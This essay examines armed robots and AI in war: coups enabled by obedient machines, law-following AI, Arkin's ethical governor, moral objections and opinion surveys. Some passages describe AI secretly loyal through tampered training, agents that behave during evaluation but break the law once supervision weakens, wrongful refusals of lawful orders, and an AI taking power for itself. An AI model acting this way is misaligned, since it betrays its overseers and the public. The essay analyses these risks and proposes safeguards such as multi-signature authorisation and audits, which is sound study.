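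A soldier must obey lawful orders but refuse manifestly unlawful ones, such as an order to shoot prisoners. American military law lets soldiers presume that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, and a soldier who refuses a lawful order risks punishment.

Refusals have sometimes saved lives. During the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968, the American helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between US soldiers and a group of villagers. He told his crew to fire on the soldiers if they started shooting, and got the villagers out. His protests helped to end the massacre, but hundreds of people were already dead. In August 1991, officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament for the leaders of a coup, which collapsed after three days.

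Refusing an order doesn't always prevent it from being carried out. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors found another commander, and the army went in.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that obedient machines could remove this check. People who wanted to seize a country have always needed many others to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or raise the alarm. If machines do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs those people. The machines might be openly loyal to a head of state, or secretly loyal to someone who tampered with their training. If the loyalty is secret, even the government that deployed them wouldn't know whom they would obey.

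How much of the check disappears depends on how many people a robot force needs. Suppose a plot requires 1,200 armed robots, and each person involved has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. With $n$ people, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-0.99^{\,n}$$

At Fort Irwin's ratio of 2.5 people per robot, the plot needs 3,000 people and exposure is practically certain. At the Army's goal of 12 robots per person, it needs 100 people and the chance of exposure falls to 63 per cent. If five people could direct the whole force, the chance would be 5 per cent. Real people do not decide independently, since plotters pick those they trust and one refusal can encourage others, but a smaller plot still includes fewer people who might object.

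Ukraine's armed robots need so many operators that they pose little danger of this kind today. But the Pentagon is developing software that would let one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. The software is intended to reduce operators' workload, but it would also reduce the number of people who could refuse an order.

### Machines that follow the law

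One answer is to build refusal into the machines. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that developers design AI agents that obey the law even when the people they work for want them to break it. The agents would have legal duties without becoming legal persons with rights. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, apply this to government and want officials to verify that agents will refuse illegal instructions before giving them public power.

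The agents would have to follow only some laws. O'Keefe's earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, refers to a defined set of human rules, which the AI would interpret as a lawyer does and as if they applied to a human. For a soldier robot, the set could be as small as the rules on attacks and the constitutional limits on using troops at home. One attraction is that these rules already exist, so developers don't have to choose a morality for the robot.

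O'Keefe and colleagues intended their proposal for agents that do expert work on a computer. It could also apply to a language model that plans a mission. A driving policy cannot judge whether an order is legal, so a robot without a language model must get its legal limits from another source.

It is also unclear whether training can make an agent obey the law reliably. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds the legal part of the proposal workable but doubts the technical part. An agent might comply during evaluation and then break the law once supervision weakens. As with hidden backdoors, good behaviour in tests would do little to rule this out.

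A robot that refuses only the orders it judges unlawful will still make mistakes. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is unlawful, and the robot refuses 95 per cent of unlawful orders but also 0.1 per cent of lawful ones. Out of 100,000 orders, it will refuse about 110, of which about 100 are lawful, and some of those could be orders to cover soldiers under fire. The same robot would be much more useful during a coup, when many of its orders would be unlawful, but an army would have to tolerate its wrongful refusals for years beforehand.

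People could also deceive the robot. An enemy might paint red crosses on ammunition trucks to get it to hold fire. A plotter might divide a coup into orders that look innocent, such as blocking a bridge or guarding a television station, and describe the operation as a response to terrorists. Human soldiers can be deceived this way too, but they can find out what is happening by listening to the radio, as the conscripts in Algeria did, or calling home.

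The objection that worries governments most is loss of control. NSPM-11 calls for steerable systems, and a machine that can overrule its commander for good reasons may also do so for bad ones. The risk depends largely on what the machine can do when it refuses. Thompson was ready to shoot at his own side, and few people would want a robot to be able to do that. A robot could instead be limited to declining an order and reporting it, and its operators could still switch it off. Such a robot wouldn't take part in a massacre, though it couldn't stop others from carrying one out.

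Complete obedience also creates a control problem. In the online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, one participant argued that people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could hardly use humans to keep it in check. If the AI had its own goals, it could then take power for itself.

### Safeguards outside the robot

Other safeguards don't depend on the robot's judgement. An army could require several people to authorise the most dangerous decisions, such as arming robots inside the country. If any three of five keyholders must sign, a plotter needs three accomplices, or two if the plotter holds a key. The arrangement can also survive some disruption. If each keyholder is reachable 90 per cent of the time, independently, the chance of getting three signatures is

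$$\sum_{i=3}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\,0.9^{\,i}\,0.1^{\,5-i}\approx0.99$$

Requiring all five keyholders would reduce it to 0.59. They must answer to different institutions, because a president who appoints all five can also replace them. Using keyholders would be far too slow for individual shots.

Engineers could also fix legal limits before deployment, in a small program like the sentry's gate. The program might keep a robot's weapons locked anywhere near the parliament, regardless of its planner's output. Such a limit is easy to check and hard to bypass by persuasion, but it can't respond to circumstances. Ukraine had to defend its capital in 2022, and a lock on weapons around Kyiv would have helped the invader. A country that may have to fight in its own capital needs a way to lift the limit in an emergency, perhaps with the same three signatures.

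Neither measure would stop a hidden loyalty if the person who planted it could also alter the lock. Outside auditors would have to look for it, and they would need the training data and a record of who changed the software and when, because trials are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Buying robots from several suppliers would also help, since someone who corrupted one supplier's software would control only part of the force.

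| Safeguard | Best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that refuses unlawful orders | Openly illegal commands | Misjudgement and deception |
| Several authorisers | One leader acting alone | Keyholders chosen for their loyalty |
| Limits fixed before deployment | Use in forbidden places | Real emergencies in those places |
| Outside audit | Hidden loyalties | Auditors who lack access or skill |

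Whoever controls software updates could undo most of these safeguards by sending out a version without them. The robots should therefore reject any update to their safety software unless several people have signed it, at least one of them outside the military chain of command. In its announcements about the Autonomous Warfare Command, the Pentagon has discussed money, careers and purchasing, but not who would hold the signing keys.

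## Moral arguments for and against machines that kill

Signing keys and legal limits determine who can use an armed robot and where, but not whether a machine should ever decide to kill. Better engineering could answer objections that depend on the machine's mistakes, but others would apply even to a robot that made none. To tell these apart, it helps to ask which objections would remain if a robot made fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers do in the same situations, though nobody has shown that such a robot exists.

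### The duty to spare soldiers

In 2010 the philosopher Bradley Strawser argued that armies fighting a just war should use remotely piloted aircraft. The argument rests on what Strawser called the principle of unnecessary risk:

1. A commander who orders someone to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to deadly risk that does nothing to help achieve it.
2. An uncrewed machine can sometimes achieve the goal with less risk to soldiers, without injustice and without making the world worse.
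3. In those cases, other things being equal, the commander must use the machine.

Strawser sees drones as the latest step in a long history of moving fighters further from their enemies, according to *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2014). *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) extends this reasoning to weapons that select their own targets. Mike LeBlanc of Foundation, which makes humanoid robots, goes further. He told TIME, in an article reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), that there is a "moral imperative" to send robots to war instead of soldiers.

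The best reply is that a remotely operated robot already keeps soldiers out of the trench. The principle therefore supports autonomous targeting only where remote operation fails to protect people, for example because jamming cuts the link or operators have to stay within range of enemy guns, as they did at Fort Irwin. Armies could find out how often this happens by recording how many operators and mechanics are killed or wounded while working with remotely controlled robots, and estimating how many of those casualties autonomous targeting would have prevented.

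A robot that made fewer unlawful attacks than soldiers would strengthen Strawser's argument, because commanders would no longer have to weigh their soldiers' safety against civilians' safety. The argument's second premise could still be false if such robots made the world worse in another way, for example by making wars more common.

### Arkin's case for a more lawful robot

Ron Arkin argues that fear, anger and exhaustion lead soldiers to break the law of war, and that a robot without them could follow it more consistently. The robot would only have to comply better than the average soldier.

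Arkin bases the first premise mainly on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls the numbers of war crimes that troops admitted to, or saw and did not report, "staggering". The survey is evidence that soldiers often fall short, but it doesn't measure how often they shoot someone unlawfully when they have to decide whether to fire, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. Emotions can also prevent crimes. Hugh Thompson, the pilot who protected villagers at My Lai, was almost certainly acting partly on emotion.

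Arkin's proposed design, which Arkin set out in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, includes an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the robot's decision-making software and its weapons. When the software proposes an attack, the governor can allow it, change it or block it. A prototype for a simulated drone worked in five steps:

1. Turn sensor readings, maps and orders into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a hospital".
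2. Check that the recogniser is certain enough about the target.
3. Check the prohibitions, which come from the law of war and the orders for the mission. Block the attack if any of them applies.
4. Check for an obligation. The robot may fire only if an order, such as "attack enemy convoys", requires it to.
5. Search for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians and buildings while still destroying the target. If the harm is too great for the target's importance, try a less powerful weapon, and block the attack if none is acceptable.

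In symbols, the governor enforces

$$\text{fire}\ \Rightarrow\ \lambda\ge\tau,\quad \text{no rule in } F \text{ applies},\quad \text{some rule in } O \text{ applies},\quad h\le H(v)$$

where $\lambda$ is the recogniser's certainty and $\tau$ the minimum set before the mission. $F$ is the set of prohibitions and $O$ the set of obligations. The estimated harm $h$ must not exceed $H(v)$, the most that the governor allows for a target of military importance $v$. In the prototype, $v$ ran from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justified no harm to civilians or their property, and only a target rated 5 justified a high level.

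In one simulation the drone detected enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the permitted zone. The governor blocked the attack because it classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. The other simulation, which Arkin and colleagues later reused in their assurance case, involved a convoy, a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor chose an aiming point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The researchers had made up the figures for the weapons' effects, so the simulations show that the logic runs but don't test whether its estimates of harm are right.

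Applying the governor's rules is easier than supplying it with accurate information. In a real battle, it would need to have information on whether the people in view are combatants, whether any have surrendered, how many civilians are nearby and how much the target matters at that moment. The prototype's rule for surrendering or wounded enemies was to stop the attack and ask friendly forces to take them prisoner, but it had no method for recognising them. Arkin explicitly assumed that accurate recognition, with reliable measures of certainty, would become possible. An overconfident recogniser like the Air Force's would pass the second step even when it was wrong, and the third step would fail if the map didn't mark a school. As with the sentry's gate, engineers could prove that the governor applies its rules correctly, but not that its information is true.

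The computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubts that machines will be able to reliably distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionality in the foreseeable future, according to ZDNet Korea's *[피지컬AI와 윤리] 킬러 로봇과 드론의 최종 통제권*. His objection applies to today's machines, and a robot that made fewer unlawful attacks would overcome it. Settling the disagreement would require comparing soldiers, machines and remote operators, which nobody has yet done.

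### Who is responsible

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't misidentified them. It has reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks who should stand trial:

1. An army may use only weapons that leave somebody responsible for the deaths they cause.
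2. The programmers aren't responsible if they warned the army of the risk, or if the machine has learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because a machine that truly chooses its own targets is outside the commander's control.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody is responsible, so armies should not use such machines.

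Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that killing people without anyone having to answer for it treats them like vermin, and that their families deserve to know who killed them and why. The fourth premise might fail for a very advanced machine. But a machine that could really suffer would matter morally as much as a soldier does, so there would be no moral gain in sending it into battle in a soldier's place.

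Sparrow thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would solve the problem only for a time, because faster fighting and unreliable radio links will push armies to drop the requirement. A version of the problem can also arise while humans still approve attacks. If an operator approves an attack because software mislabeled the target, it is unclear how much blame the operator deserves.

Sparrow compares these machines to child soldiers, who can make choices but can't fully answer for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the same comparison against him. The Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda abducted children and made them kill, and its leader, Joseph Kony, is plainly responsible for those killings. Anyone who gives weapons to a person unfit to use them is responsible for the result, and so is anyone who deploys an unfit robot.

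Simpson and Müller accept a smaller responsibility gap. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge and kills people, nobody is to blame, because the resources needed to make the bridge stronger were better used elsewhere. Similarly, a robot could meet a reasonable standard of reliability and still occasionally kill a civilian without anyone being to blame. The question is then whether it is fair to impose that risk on civilians.

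One moral argument uses an example about public safety. Suppose 20 million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy would reduce the deaths to 11, but only by making the risk five times higher for a million people, which seems unfair to them. Another would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest. About 10 people would die, and nobody would face a higher risk than before.

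Robots resemble the second policy if they protect one side's soldiers and reduce the danger to the other side's civilians. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. A force with robots must put civilians at less risk of unjust death than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technology allows. Like the legal duty to take precautions, the second condition would rule out an autonomous robot wherever a remotely operated one would endanger civilians less.

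Himmelreich (2019) disputes the third premise in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon to patrol a region doesn't control which target it hits, but does control the risk, because no target will be hit unless the commander gives the order. Himmelreich compares this to a killer who starts a machine that will randomly kill one of two victims. The killer is responsible for the death despite not controlling which victim dies.

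A commander can be responsible without being to blame. In another of Himmelreich's examples, the leader of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue, and both the climber and a rescuer die. The leader must explain the decision and may owe an apology, but may have done nothing wrong.

Himmelreich's reply is convincing about control but does not settle whether commanders know enough to be responsible. A commander can hardly answer for a risk that nobody could have estimated. Asking commanders for forecasts before each exercise, as suggested earlier, would test whether they can predict how often a robot will go wrong. Commanders and engineers may each bear their own part of the responsibility, but, as Schieman notes, it is not obvious who takes over the part that a soldier would have borne for pulling the trigger.

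If a robot made fewer unlawful attacks, the responsibility gap would arise less often, but each remaining attack would still raise the question of who is responsible. In that sense Sparrow's objection survives. It is weak against current machines, because Sparrow himself compares existing autonomous weapons to artillery, whose users are responsible when a shell goes astray. His argument was about machines with something like beliefs and values of their own, which a sentry gun with target-recognition software lacks. A robot that keeps learning in the field would be a harder case. This moral gap is separate from the legal gap that command responsibility leaves.

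### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has long campaigned against autonomous weapons, objects that delegating the decision removes it from human moral and legal judgement. Asaro told TIME that the machines will "never understand the ethical implications of their actions". The argument runs roughly as follows:

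1. Even an enemy soldier who is a lawful target has a right that someone who understands the value of a human life should make the decision to take it.
2. A machine understands nothing of the kind.
3. Letting a machine make that decision therefore wrongs the person it kills, even if the attack is lawful.

The usual reply is that shells, bombs and mines don't understand anything either. *Robots and Respect* (2016), which responds to a later article where Sparrow developed the point about respect, calls the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones "illusory". Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, note that critics of autonomous weapons have struggled to explain why it matters so much whether a human or a machine kills a soldier.

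Artillery is a better example for this reply than mines, because Sparrow thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong for the same reason as autonomous weapons, which is that nobody decides who will die. A crew shelling a wood may never see the soldiers in it or know how many there are. Defenders of the dignity argument can answer that somebody at least decided to shell that wood at that time. But somebody also decides to switch on an autonomous sentry at a certain place for the night. That decision is earlier and less specific, so the difference seems to be one of degree. Anyone who thinks this difference is decisive has to say how specific a decision must be, and may have to condemn some artillery fire as well.

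Simpson and Müller expect the feeling of disrespect to fade as people get used to robots, as it did with artillery. They point out that convention partly determines what counts as an insult. Their prediction may be good, but people can also get used to things that are wrong. Surveys can show whether people feel disrespected by the use of robots and whether that feeling is fading, but not whether it is justified.

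The dignity argument doesn't depend on robots making mistakes, so it would still apply to robots that followed the law more closely. It is less clear how much weight it should have. Accepting it would mainly protect lawful targets from being killed by robots, and human soldiers could still kill them. A civilian whom a panicking soldier shoots by mistake does not die a more dignified death than one whom a robot misidentifies. If robots would save many civilians, the argument's defenders have to explain why the manner of a soldier's death matters more than those lives. The argument also doesn't apply to robots that attack only unoccupied equipment.

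### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make two objections to autonomous weapons, though they also find it plausible that the duty to spare soldiers extends to these weapons.

The first objection is that moral judgement can't be reduced to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes go wrong where a sensible person would not. This objection was stronger when designers expected to write the rules by hand, as in Arkin's governor. A language model learns from examples and can respond to situations that no rule covers, though it may not judge them well. Researchers could test this by giving models and experienced officers the same unfamiliar cases and having independent experts mark the answers without knowing who wrote them. Because a lawful attack can still be wrong,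 a robot that made fewer unlawful attacks would answer much of this objection but not all of it.

Their second objection would apply even to a machine that judged every case correctly. Killing in war should be done for the right reasons, such as protecting innocent people, and a machine can't act for reasons at all. Purves and colleagues compare it to a sociopath who obeys every rule but is unmoved by the moral reasons behind them. Most people would be uneasy about an army that deliberately recruited large numbers of such soldiers, even if they behaved faultlessly.

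*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) replies that real soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or for revenge. A machine can't act for right or wrong reasons, and that may be better than relying on soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, have good motives. How often soldiers act from bad motives is partly a factual question, but it is hard to study because people misreport their motives.

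*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that this objection and Sparrow's both depend on an incoherent picture of the weapon. Roughly, if a machine really makes decisions, it looks like an agent that could be blamed for them. If it doesn't, the reasons that matter are those of the people who built and deployed it, and those reasons may be very good.

The second objection would still apply to a robot that followed the law more closely, but it is only one consideration among several. Purves and colleagues accept that a large enough moral advantage over human soldiers could outweigh it. They similarly accept that a mine able to tell soldiers from civilians could be a better weapon overall than an ordinary mine, even though it would raise a new objection by choosing whom to kill without having the right reasons.

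### Making war easier to start

The last argument is that leaders will start more wars if robots fight in place of their soldiers. Leaders hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers will die, and without that deterrent they will start wars they would otherwise have avoided. The harm from those wars may exceed the harm that the robots prevent. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities told TIME that "the human cost of war sometimes keeps us out of war". The same article gives the example of an uncrewed submarine sent to break a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. Sending or sinking the submarine would seem less provocative than sending or sinking a crewed warship, so each side might take a step towards war that it would not have risked with sailors aboard.

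Simpson and Müller call this objection serious and leave it open. It also exposes a limit in their comparison of $r_1$ and $r_2$, which takes the war as given. Suppose soldiers make 4 unlawful attacks in every 1,000 encounters and robots make 2. If robots lead a government to fight two and a half times as much, then 10,000 encounters become 25,000:

$$10{,}000\times0.004=40\qquad\qquad 25{,}000\times0.002=50$$

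Each encounter would be half as dangerous to civilians, but the total number of unlawful attacks would rise by a quarter. Destruction and lawful deaths would also rise.

One reply to the argument that sparing soldiers makes governments less careful about going to war is that it would also count against body armour, battlefield medicine and remotely operated robots. Few people want soldiers to die so that their government will be more careful. Another reply is that some of the wars made easier to start could be justified, such as an intervention to stop a massacre that no government will risk its soldiers to prevent. Robots could also help a country defend itself with fewer people, which might deter an invasion.

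LeBlanc predicts that huge robot armies would deter each other as nuclear weapons do, and that war between them would become an "economic conflict". Nothing in Ukraine supports this yet. Robots there have not removed people from the war, and a side that is losing its robots has a reason to attack the factories that build the enemy's robots and the people who operate them.

The assumption that casualties restrain leaders is also uncertain. Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses. Democracies may be more sensitive to casualties, but they also use drones where they would probably have avoided war anyway, so counting their drone strikes proves little. Researchers could run crisis games in which they randomly assign teams of officials either crewed forces or robots, and compare how often each group attacks. Nobody dies in a game, so the results would need checking against records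 of actual decisions, particularly cases in which a government refused to send troops and then approved an uncrewed mission with the same aim.

This objection would still apply if robots followed the law more closely, and it might even become stronger, because fear of killing civilians also restrains governments. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2026), Elke Schwarz argues that asking how to make weapons comply with the law is the wrong place to start, and that people should ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future. Unlike the objections about dignity and reasons, this one also applies to remotely operated robots, so keeping a human in the loop would not answer it. Requiring parliament to approve uncrewed attacks in the same way as sending troops might help, because it would bring back some of the political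 restraint without putting anyone in danger.

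## Surveys of the public and of soldiers

A government's freedom to send robots to war depends partly on what voters will accept, and public opinion may also matter in law. The Martens clause, which dates from the 1899 Hague Convention, protects people in war under the "dictates of the public conscience" even where no treaty covers the case. Campaigners for a ban argue that autonomous weapons violate this clause because most people oppose them.

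### Plain questions

In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Carpenter (2013) asked American adults how they felt about such weapons and let them explain why in their own words. About 55 per cent were opposed.

Ipsos later ran larger polls for the campaign against these weapons. In late 2018 it questioned 18,795 people in 26 countries. It told them that the weapons would select and attack targets "without human intervention", unlike current drones, and asked how they felt about their use in war. On average, 61 per cent were opposed and 22 per cent in favour, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2019). Americans opposed the weapons by 52 per cent to 24, while Indians supported them by 50 per cent to 37. Two years later, a similar poll of 20,505 adults in 28 countries gave almost the same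 averages, 61 and 21 per cent, according to Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021).

These were online polls, which reach some populations better than others. In *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024), Ipsos warns that its samples in countries such as India, Brazil and China are more urban, better educated or richer than the general population.

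Surveys can find more support for a treaty banning autonomous weapons than opposition to the weapons themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Europe Poll Supports Killer Robots Ban* (2019) reports that, across ten European countries, almost three in four people wanted their governments to work for a ban. The difference may come partly from which countries were surveyed, but someone who doesn't mind their own army having such weapons could still want a treaty that stops Russia from having them.

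### Two answers from the same people

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the most recent large survey, for which Ipsos questioned 1,000 internet users in each of nine countries between January and March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"), so 4 is neutral. The mildest use was analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes. The most extreme was a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

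The same people also rated, again from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that using lethal autonomous weapon systems is morally unacceptable. The table gives the average rating for six of the countries.

| Country | Satellite analysis is appropriate | Autonomous defence system is appropriate | Lethal autonomous weapons are unacceptable | Could not rate the defence system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.08 | 3.89 | 5.52 | 23% |
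| Germany | 5.33 | 4.15 | 5.65 | 25% |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.31 | 5.15 | 22% |
| France | 5.39 | 4.42 | 5.39 | 33% |
| Spain | 5.30 | 4.87 | 5.71 | 20% |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.06 | 5.36 | 10% |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in all nine countries, but its average rating was below neutral (4) only in Britain, where the difference was within the margin of error of about 0.14. In Spain and Taiwan, people on average called lethal autonomous weapons unacceptable but rated one such weapon fairly appropriate.

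The wording probably explains much of this. A "defence system" sounds milder than a "lethal autonomous weapon", and "enemy units" could mean vehicles rather than people. The survey's three statements about the ethics of autonomous weapons were also all critical, so people who tend to agree with any statement would have seemed more opposed than they were.

Of the other opinions Jungherr and colleagues measured, the belief that AI benefits society was most strongly linked to support for military AI. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 for a view of military force one point more favourable. Moral objection to lethal autonomy was almost unrelated to the overall score. It was linked to lower ratings of the autonomous defence system, but this link was about a quarter as strong as the one for belief in AI's benefits.

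Oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive. The researchers suggest that a dangerous technology may seem more necessary if rivals are going to have it. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings on every question, which would also exaggerate the link between support and the perceived benefits of AI.

### Protecting troops

*Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) reports a survey of Americans that tested how far support for autonomous weapons depends on context. Among respondents asked a plain question, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Others first read that the weapons would protect American troops, or that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, and Horowitz concludes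 that it was too early to claim that autonomous weapons offend the public conscience.

Carpenter (2016), in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, objects that the prompts were leading. Respondents read about possible advantages but never about robots that malfunction or kill civilians. She also argues that conscience concerns what people think is right, so people may still morally object to a weapon even if they make exceptions when told it is useful.

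Horowitz replies that few people have firm opinions on the subject and that the rest will form theirs by hearing politicians and campaigners argue. A question asked without a prompt is also biased, because someone who dislikes all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too. Carpenter had already shown that people were opposed without a prompt, so Horowitz didn't add one in which the weapons performed worse.

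Surveys that ask the plain question record a first reaction, and those that add prompts show how one side of a public debate might change it. Researchers would also have to test the other side's arguments to predict the outcome of a real debate. People who support autonomous weapons to protect troops might be just as happy with a robot that has a human operator.

*AI on the Battlefield* (2025), a study of 2,500 Americans, found that support for lethal autonomous weapons also rose when people learned that rivals or allies were already developing them.

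### Whether accuracy changes minds

A later experiment did offer a remotely operated alternative. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka gave each of 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a UN-approved operation against insurgents. Respondents said whether they preferred the commander to send a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to misidentify its target and in whether they mentioned who would be responsible for civilian deaths.

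Americans were reluctant to choose the autonomous drone, but many changed their minds if its risk of error was even slightly lower. A follow-up survey found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity increased opposition. Most respondents' objections therefore seem closer to Sharkey's doubts about accuracy than to the dignity argument.

Accuracy affects public opinion outside the United States too. In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of error had similar effects in all four countries, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

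Chinese respondents were the most supportive in that experiment and also gave the highest average ratings in the survey by Jungherr and colleagues. Yet in the Ipsos poll of late 2018, 60 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons, slightly more than in Britain or the United States. Opinion in China may have changed since then, but the questions differed too much to tell from these figures.

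In all these experiments, the researchers told people the risk of error. No government could honestly do that today, because nobody has made the necessary comparison in realistic conditions. A real public debate would largely be about whether to believe the army's figures. The experiments suggest that a government could win over many opponents with convincing figures, and might do so even if the figures were false, at least until the first widely reported mistake.

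### Whether soldiers would serve beside them

In Carpenter's survey, protecting soldiers was by far the most common kind of reason people gave for supporting autonomous weapons. But military personnel, veterans and people with relatives in the forces were more opposed to the weapons than the general public, and active-duty troops were the most opposed. The result for active-duty troops may be unreliable, because only about one American adult in 200 is on active duty, so an ordinary sample of 1,000 adults would include about five.

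Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the largest of the military surveys, covered trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2019. The Canberra Times' *The robot warriors defence trainees are unwilling to serve with* reports that 800 of them answered a question about how willing they would be to deploy in a team "involving robots to achieve a combat mission", in scenarios that gave the robots different amounts of independence. Most said they would be "unwilling" or "somewhat unwilling" when the robots were most independent.

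These trainees' views matter because their generation will be the first to use autonomous systems systematically, as Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) point out in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*. But the trainees were at the start of their careers and answering questions about hypothetical robots. Soldiers also seldom choose their unit's equipment, so reluctance is more likely to affect how they use a robot than whether they are given one. They might leave it behind, or micromanage it, as American soldiers did in the DARPA and Army experiments.

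Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has surveyed more senior people, in a study described in Brookings' *Trust but verify*. Nearly 100 American officers each read nine randomly assembled descriptions of military AI and rated how much they would trust it as a partner. They were most comfortable with non-lethal uses, and would trust a lethal system more if it protected their own troops. Showing each officer several descriptions is a good way to find out which features matter, but the 800 or so ratings came from fewer than 100 people, and Lushenko makes clear that they were not a representative sample.

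Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve weapons they don't trust. If so, an army can't take its officers' approval of a robot as evidence that they would rely on it in battle.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a separate experiment from October 2023, in which Army and Naval War College officers' trust in AI that helps with strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. The West Point cadets in the automation-bias study also relied more on an adviser that the researchers described as well tested. Evidence of reliability therefore seems to matter to soldiers as well as to the public, although none of the military studies tested its effect in the same way as the drone experiment.

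Soldiers may also want evidence from the robot itself. One feature Galliott and Wyatt asked about was a way to see how confident a robot is in its decisions. This would be useful only if the confidence was justified, which it was not in the Air Force's targeting program.

### Who gets the blame

In the Ipsos poll of 2020–21, about 53 per cent of those who opposed autonomous weapons agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. In the drone experiment, however, mentioning the commander's responsibility did not measurably increase support for the autonomous drone, though it should have if unaccountability were a main cause of opposition.

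There are at least two explanations. People may oppose the weapons for other reasons and agree with any criticism a pollster offers. Or they may not believe that an army would punish a commander for a machine's mistake, in which case a statement in a survey wouldn't reassure them, but seeing a commander put on trial might.

The public tends to blame a human operator less as the machine does more by itself. That might be fair, since the operator has less control, but it could also tempt commanders to exaggerate a robot's autonomy after something goes wrong.

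The evidence on soldiers is harder to use. Galliott and Wyatt asked respondents to rank a list of candidates from "most responsible" to "somewhat responsible". The lowest rank still assigns some responsibility, so the answers can't show how many respondents think nobody would be responsible. Even a better question would measure only whether people perceive a responsibility gap, while whether one exists depends on the moral arguments.

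### Opinions without experience

Hardly any of these respondents can have used an armed robot, and many members of the public know that their knowledge is limited. In the 2026 survey, a third of French respondents and nearly a quarter of British ones did not rate the autonomous defence system. Survey answers could also change quickly in either direction once such weapons are in the news.

Soldiers with more experience would be better judges of some things, such as whether a robot is worth maintaining. But they couldn't tell from experience how rarely it makes a serious mistake, because one unit carries out too few missions. A majority in a survey also wouldn't show whether a weapon is morally acceptable, because most people in a country can be wrong about how to treat its enemies, who don't take part in its polls.

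None of the surveys described here included Ukrainian soldiers, who have the most experience with ground robots. Nearly all of that experience is with remotely operated machines, so they could say more about mud, jamming and maintenance than about robots that choose their own targets. In a useful survey, researchers would pick units at random, including those that had given up on robots, and ask soldiers about particular missions. They could, for example, ask wounded soldiers whether they would rather wait for a robot or for stretcher-bearers, and ask the stretcher-bearers the same question.
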